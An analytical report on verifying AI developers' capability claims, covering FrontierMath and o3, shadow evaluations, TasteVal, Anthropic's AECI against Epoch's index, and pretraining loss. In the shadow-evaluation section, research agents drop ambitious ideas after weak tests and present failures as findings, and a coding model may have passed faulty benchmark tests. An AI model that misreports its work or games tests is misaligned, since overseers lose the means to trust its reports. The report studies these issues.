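| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
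| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI's test could reliably catch only a large exaggeration. If OpenAI had overstated GPT-5's true score by 3 points, the test would have flagged it only about 28% of the time. An overstatement would need to be about 6 points for GPT-5 and 9 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

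Averaging the eight comparisons makes it easier to detect a bias that all developers share. The reported scores are 0.7 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. If every developer had added 3 points to its score, the difference would probably have shown up in the average.

### Why a match says little about private tests

A developer that publishes a GPQA score knows that anyone with access to the model can check it. A developer that exaggerated only when nobody could catch it would therefore report an accurate GPQA score, just as an honest developer would. Epoch AI's results are evidence against general carelessness and against developers inflating every score they publish, but they are weak evidence about whether developers report private test results accurately.

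GPQA also leaves less room for honest mistakes, because its questions are fixed and each has one correct answer. Private engineering tests depend on more choices, including the hardware. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had run its private language-model training task on machines with different processors, so a model's measured speedup depended partly on which machine it got. Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 34.77× to 50.67×. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by 59%, and Anthropic also found that it had printed the wrong score in that model's system card.

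The original scores made several models look weaker than they were. In a risk assessment, such an error can make a model look safer, though it didn't help Anthropic advertise these models. Outsiders could not have found the problem because they didn't have the task or the machines.

Outsiders can still find inconsistencies between system cards. In the June card, Anthropic lists 42.42× as the published score for Claude Mythos Preview, but it had reported 51.91× in that model's own card. The corrected score is 60.81×, which is either 43% or 17% higher, depending on which earlier figure is right.

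### o3's two scores on FrontierMath

The best-known failure to reproduce a developer's score involves Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

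OpenAI had qualified its claim. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, attributes the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a lot of computing power on each answer. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later measurement.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: a stronger harness, more computing power and a different set of problems. The different problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, the score on those would be only 16%.

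Epoch AI's own settings may have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. An outside score can therefore be too low for the same reasons as a developer's.

The model had changed too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* cites Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the released version was better optimised for speed and practical use. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles, that the released model was a different one and had less computing power for each answer.

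ARC Prize had tested both versions itself. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December model scored 76% on its lower compute setting and 88% on its higher one, while the released model scored 41% on low and 53% on medium. On high, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize ran the tests both times, so exaggeration by OpenAI cannot explain the drop from 76% to 53%. That drop is 1.0 in log-odds, and the FrontierMath drop from 25.2% to 10% is 1.1. The changes in the model and its computing power could therefore account for nearly the whole FrontierMath gap. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may have raised its ARC score.

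OpenAI's 25% score was probably real, but it came from a model and a compute budget that its customers never got. The same could be true of a score on a private research suite, and outsiders would have no later measurement to reveal it.

Both figures also came from a flawed test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes. Wrong answer keys and faulty questions could have lowered both scores, so neither precisely measures o3's mathematical ability.

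### Checking for an advantage from access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it received permission shortly before the o3 announcement and should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI has most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI withholds some solutions, so it can test whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

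Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes such a test. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The easier tiers contain only 53 problems with withheld solutions, so the test would usually miss a true advantage of 10 points.

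An earlier result is some evidence against memorisation. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 hardest problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Developers could allow a similar check on their private suites by letting an outside group write some of the tasks and keep them secret.

A developer's published figure can also change before anyone repeats the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared versions of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. One score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI also raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize test, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99%. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. ARC Prize measured 99.9%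 with an especially powerful setup, which supports the final figure.

### Unpublished tasks set by outsiders

Outsiders who cannot run a developer's private test suite can write their own unpublished research tasks. The developer then has no control over which tasks they choose.

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an early version to an unnamed outside partner. The partner had an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated, from people's work on a simplified version of the task, that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found. Nobody measured how long a person would take on the full task.

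The result is consistent with a large improvement, but five insights are too few to establish one. If each model had the same chance of finding each insight, independently of the rest, a split at least this favourable to the newer model would occur about a quarter of the time. The testers also read the model's work and saw it test hypotheses and debug failures competently, which adds some support.

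They also saw it misjudge the quality of its ideas and draw overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time limit kept it from finding the last insight and finishing the task. Because of the time limit, the result may understate its ability. But the task had a clear goal and fairly fast feedback, so it was easier to automate than much AI research.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR ran a broader test on it, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that the model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability, so these tests alone could not have ruled out faster progress. METR also relied on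 some information from Anthropic.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on a research question that people have already answered in an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from those a model normally handles.

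The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and full internet access. The researchers gave the agents five days, then added a sixth because both had judged their own papers too weak for acceptance.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing all but one of the technical problems they met. They also proposed ideas similar to the original authors' first approaches. But they abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after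 five. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000.

The choice of reviewer made a large difference. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, recommended acceptance all four times the agents sent it a draft. A separate AI reviewer available to the agents never recommended acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues found that it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents responded to its criticisms mostly by adding caveats.

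Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. These biases could have lowered the scores somewhat, though probably not from an acceptable score to 1 or 2. The study also didn't test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months, and a researcher with six days might have failed too.

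When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw probably didn't cause them. METR's judgment tasks revealed a similar weakness.

These results are consistent with developers' reports of useful help from AI, because a model could save weeks of engineering and still be unable to carry out an open-ended project. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for Sol does not mention this. They don't know how much of leading companies' progress depends on open-ended projects rather than on improving a known measure step by step.

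### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower part of research judgment, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results when someone else has chosen the problem. They built eight private tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist attacks.

The model under test acts as the researcher but may not write or run experiment code. It describes each experiment to a second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, which carries it out and reports the results. The model can use one H100 processor for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour limit. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

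Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

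The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, a slope ratio of about 4.7. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, ignoring how quickly models reached them, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months with no significant acceleration.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 95% has a compute multiplier of 0.5, while one that matches the expert's full score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model scores only about 5% higher but has twice the multiplier. A developer with a similar private suite could therefore report a large acceleration or none from the same runs.

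If TasteVal is right, public ECI scores would not have led an outsider to expect such fast improvement in experimental judgment either. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before.

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human expert's. On TasteVal, a model can submit a solution and usually get a score within ten minutes, while the shadow evaluations provided no such measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the multipliers of two other models fell by roughly half. The drops were not statistically significant with so few tasks, but they suggest that the models' success depends partly on having a score to improve.

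TasteVal also provides little evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI models' solutions, and it classified none as containing a newly invented component. It didn't classify any of the human experts' solutions that way either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so other researchers cannot easily repeat their results. The tasks are also harder to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testers have to send the tasks there. Epoch AI avoided sending its tasks to DeepSeek when testing one DeepSeek model by running it on another company's servers, which is possible only when a developer lets others host the model.

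## Company capability indices against the public index

Results on a single test can depend heavily on the scoring rule, so some developers also combine many tests into an index. Anthropic first published its index, the AECI, on April 7, 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had risen along a nearly straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Over the following weeks, outsiders tried to work out whether the model would also stand out on Epoch AI's public index.

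### How Anthropic built the AECI

Anthropic started with Epoch AI's method, combined the public results with results from its own tests in one dataset, and used IRT to estimate all the difficulties together. If it had fitted the two sets separately, a score of 150 could have meant different things in each. It treated different configurations of a model, such as one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, as separate models. For the trend, it used only each model's best configuration and left out models that did not set a new company record.

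A new model's score is based on only a small part of this dataset. Anthropic later wrote that it had used 25 evaluations for each launch up to Claude Opus 4.7.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, and scores close to 100% barely narrow down a model's place on the scale. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview wide error bars, which it calculated by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

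Such resampling can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection of benchmarks. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used capability tests that it already tracked, which prevented it from choosing tests to suit the result, but those tests may still favour its models because a company tends to track what it is trying to improve.

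### The size of the jump

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. With the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio is about 2.0, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method.

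The highest ratio is the least reliable because only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. An error of 2 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the recent rate by 12 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.8. The lowest ratio is less sensitive to such an error because it covers a longer period, but it also depends on Mythos Preview's score being accurate.

Anthropic had intended the index mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. Once the line bent upwards, the index could no longer rule this out, and Anthropic had to argue from other evidence that AI was not the cause.

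### Anthropic's four reasons

The most direct of Anthropic's four reasons is that it traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information but did not publish the details because they are commercially sensitive, which makes this the hardest of the four reasons for anyone else to check.

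Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the jump in the index cannot show what Mythos Preview itself contributes. This is correct, but the earlier models may still have caused the jump. For the same reason, any speedup in Anthropic's research from Mythos Preview would not appear in the index until a later model came out.

Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress had less than doubled, partly because testing promising ideas still takes computing power.

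Anthropic followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it investigated only positive claims and so would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed.

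Anthropic described the four reasons as independent, but all rely at least partly on information from its own staff. Most of the outside work therefore examined the size of the jump rather than its cause.

### Converting the AECI to the public scale

Anthropic's chart included only its own models, so Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on that scale, close to the public trend. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, also got 161 by fitting a straight line to the Claude models with scores on both indices. That put Mythos Preview 1.6 months ahead of the public trend, with a range from one month behind to four months ahead. On the AECI alone, the same analysis put it five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

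These results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind. The table compares Claude models with Epoch AI's trend for record-setting reasoning models from all companies. Most models fall below a trend line like this because they set no record. The trend is based on September 2026 data, and the differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Date | Public ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
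|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 24, 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 5, 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr. 7, 2026 | about 161 (converted) | 159.5 | about +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr. 16, 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

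A company that goes from 2 points below the trend to 1.5 points above it in two months has made a large jump by its own standards but advanced the industry's best result only slightly. For example, on USAMO 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, far above earlier Claude models, but GPT-5.4 had scored 95% a month before.

### Why a converted score is not independent evidence

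The conversion changes the scale but adds no new measurement of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's private tests overrated the model by 3 points, the converted score would also be too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd first treated the two charts as rival measurements and asked which index to trust. A reader replied that both used Anthropic's data points.

The conversion also requires extrapolation, because all the models with scores on both indices were weaker than Mythos Preview. Nobody could check whether the straight line still held at that model's level.

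*How good is Mythos?* also made an estimate without the AECI. It ran Epoch AI's published code on the scores in Anthropic's system card for the public benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. The result was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. This is better evidence than a conversion because outsiders know what the tests are. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, so harness problems or contamination could affect this estimate too.

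SWE-bench Verified, one of those benchmarks, gives some reason for concern. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If none of those can be solved fairly, a model could fairly score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have guessed what the overly strict tests required or remembered the solutions. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main explanation for the model's gains.

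Replacing this benchmark with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead of the trend. Leaving out SWE-bench Pro lowered the estimate by 0.9 points. The three outside estimates differ by about 1 point, much less than the uncertainty in any of them.

The choice of date matters about as much as the choice of tests. The analysis used the general release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not use. If Anthropic had released the same model to everyone on June 9, when it released Fable 5, a score of 161 would have been about 1 point below the trend.

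### The score that Epoch AI published later

Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026 contain no score for Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is a configuration of the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 is available only to trusted partners. Both came out two months after Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is no more capable overall than Fable 5, it would probably have scored at most about 162.5, which is within the range the public trend predicted for early April.

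Fable 5's score also allows a check of Anthropic's rate of progress without AECI data. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best public score rose by 8.2 points, or about 11 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, it rose by 12.5 points in six and a half months, or about 23 points a year. The second rate is 2.1 times the first, close to Anthropic's figure of 1.86 for the same breakpoint.

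This is the best public support for the bend that Anthropic reported, but it is rough because it uses the first and last models of each period and few models altogether. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.7. A breakpoint at Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 1.6, far below Anthropic's 4.3 for the same breakpoint. The extreme ratio disappeared with two more months of data.

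The industry's best score rose at a steady 14 points a year over this period. Anthropic's models improved faster than before, but much of that was catching up. A company can catch up by training larger models or adopting methods its competitors already use, neither of which requires AI to do the research.

### The wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Epoch AI gives the original June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic gave that score to the improved October 2024 model.

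Anthropic had published the scores only as a chart, so the consultant read the values off the plotted points. Anthropic corrected the scale nine days after the Mythos Preview card.

On Epoch AI's scale, the October model scores 134.3. If Anthropic used only that model's score to set the level of the AECI, the mistake lowered every score by about 4 points. But Epoch AI also fixes GPT-5 at 150. If Anthropic did the same, the mistake widened the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20, which stretched the scale by 27%. Models above GPT-5 would then score too high. For example, a model with a true score of 160 would appear at 162.7.

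Todd had heard that the estimate of 161 was slightly too high for this reason, which would put Mythos Preview even closer to the public trend. Fitting a straight line between the two indices would remove the error automatically, because a line can correct for both a shift and a stretch in the scores, whereas moving the scores by a fixed amount would not remove it.

Anthropic changed the AECI again in May, using 11 evaluations instead of 25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant. All the points on the new chart had moved slightly, and the consultant inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them with the smaller set. An outsider who combined values from two cards could mistake such a revision for progress.

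### Predicting METR's time horizon

The consultant also used the AECI to make a prediction that METR could test. Epoch AI had found that its own index was closely related to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The consultant fitted a line between the AECI and the same logarithm for earlier Claude models, with an R² above 0.99 (an R² of 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line). For Mythos Preview, the line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours.

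A close fit is unsurprising here because both quantities rise with nearly every new model, and any two quantities that rise steadily will fit a line well. A better test is whether the line predicts a model that departs from the trend, as Mythos Preview did.

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, made a lower forecast of about 16 hours on the day of the announcement. Donahue also fitted a line between METR's horizons and general capability scores, using 14 reasoning models. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, although both used nearly the same method and had very close fits.

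On May 8, METR published a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Both forecasts lie inside that interval, so the result cannot show which was better. The longest task in METR's suite takes a person 30 hours, and few tasks take more than 16. As The Decoder reported, METR thought the suite could still detect a model far more capable than the public ones, but warned against precise comparisons in this range.

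The 80% horizon was more useful because METR has many more tasks of that length. It was 3 hours and 6 minutes, a little over half of the predicted 5.5 hours. But METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic calculated the AECI score from the version it launched in April.

| | Predicted from the AECI in April | Predicted after the May revision | METR's result for the early version |
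|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 80% horizon | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The two versions may have differed considerably. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, found a substantial gap between them on some cybersecurity tests. Barry, a statistician who does some work for METR, notes that several of Mythos Preview's less impressive results came from the early version. Nobody has shown a similar gap in software engineering, so the prediction remains largely untested.

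The difference between 5.5 hours and 3.1 is about 0.8 of a doubling. At 5 points on the public index per doubling, the early version would have to have been about 4 points weaker to explain the whole miss. That is a large gap for a few weeks of additional training, though not impossible. If the gap was smaller, part of the miss came from the AECI overrating the model's ability on METR's tasks, or from ordinary error in the prediction and in METR's measurement.

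The May revision lowered the predicted 50% horizon by 16%, even though Mythos Preview had not changed. The choice of evaluations alone can therefore change the prediction by several hours.

### Why the two indices can differ honestly

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' overall scores with their scores on separate software engineering and mathematics indices. It includes only models with at least two benchmarks in each subject. Nearly every generation did better at software engineering than its overall score implied, and most did worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within 1 point of their overall scores.

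Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of the public index. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference, and Anthropic has not published its list of tests. If that guess is right, the two indices would measure different gains even with every score correct.

Suppose a new model gains 10 points in software and 4 in mathematics. An index that effectively gives software 80% of the weight would rise by 8.8 points, while one that gives it 40% would rise by 6.4. Both figures are valid, but the software-heavy index may be more relevant to AI R&D, as Todd argues, because research engineers spend more time on code than on competition mathematics.

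However, a constant advantage in software cannot explain a change in speed. The mix of tests can explain the bend only if Mythos Preview improved unusually much in the subjects that the AECI favours. The public scores partly support this. *How good is Mythos?* found the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, its best result on a high-quality benchmark. The lead was little more than a month on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The model had no clear lead on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

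The choice of subject made an even larger difference in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined cybersecurity tests into a separate index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled fewer tests and found a lead of about three weeks. Some of the earlier paper's data came from the weaker early version, which probably explains part of the difference. Mythos Preview would look like a sharp acceleration on an index with many cybersecurity tests, but might look like an ordinary new model on an index with none.

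### Whether the faster pace continued

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the faster rate would continue. The first indication came with its next model, Opus 4.7. In that model's card, Anthropic fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

This is weak evidence about AI's effect on research. Anthropic announced the two models nine days apart, so Mythos Preview had little time to help build Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview is also probably the larger model. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the jump to size. If that is right, Anthropic got a one-off gain from a larger model, while its Opus models kept improving at their usual pace.

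Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 also places that model below Mythos Preview. On the public index, Opus 4.8 was still almost 4 points below the industry trend in late May. Fable 5, the first public model of the larger class, came two months after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1.5 points above the converted estimate for that model. That is a rate of about 9 points a year, but both scores are so uncertain that the true rate could easily be twice that. On September 1, Fable 5 still had the highest public score of any Claude model.

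The public data thus fit a one-off jump better than a lasting doubling in speed. But they would look much the same if Anthropic had made faster progress on models it had not yet released.

### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own research in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

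Public scores are consistent with a steady rate of improvement, at least until August. Google's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 154.6 in February 2026, or about 11 points a year. By mid-August its best score was 157.1, from a model in the smaller Flash series. The index did not yet include any Gemini 4 model, so outsiders could not use it to check the above-trend score.

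About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The steady index and the chief's remark do not necessarily conflict. Progress may become harder as the easier improvements run out. If the index's growth would have slowed from 12 points a year to 8 without AI, AI could supply a third of the progress while the index continued to rise by 12 points a year. AI could also make releases more frequent without speeding up annual progress. Four releases a year that each add 3 points produce the same slope as two that each add 6.

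The two accounts of the cause are harder to reconcile. In October, Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend model to computing power and investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu credited AI with much of the recent gains. If both were talking about Gemini 4 Argon, they differ at least in emphasis. AI's contribution may also have grown between the period the report covered and late November. A steady index cannot show which account is right, because it measures how fast the models improved, not how fast they would have improved without AI.

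## Pretraining loss, staff surveys and code output

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of how well successive models had predicted unseen text. Both companies have also published figures on how much work their staff get done with AI. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, which are not scores on tasks, but they can work out the rate of progress each one implies and compare it with the public indices.

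### How developers measure pretraining loss

A developer trains a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement learning then trains the base model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning does not affect this loss.

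Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the last one. The tester does the same for every token in the test text and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are other names for the same quantity. At a loss of 0.99, the model gives the right token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean). At 0.76, it gives about 47%.

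### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss and stop at each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough.

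The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

METR fitted two straight lines to the loss data, leaving out one unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend.

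The ratio is so uncertain partly because progress before 2026 was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released only a few months apart. It then fell by only about 0.004 a year over the two years to o3, which had a loss of about 0.902. The rate of 0.022 averages this steep drop and the long flat stretch after it. If METR had started its earlier line at GPT-4, the line would have been flatter and the ratio higher. The ratio is also uncertain because the later line covers less than ten months.

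Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise would cancel out more than two years of progress at 0.022 a year, which would make progress before 2026 look too slow and inflate the ratio.

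OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Changes in the training data may matter more. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no better at other subjects. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models using methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed dataset. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI's loss could therefore have fallen faster because OpenAI improved its data,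 perhaps especially its code, without a similar change in how fast its researchers invented new methods.

Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI had become more efficient or had just trained larger models. If GPT-6.2 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-5.2, for example, the extra compute could explain a large drop in loss without any speedup in research.

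### Whether OpenAI was catching up

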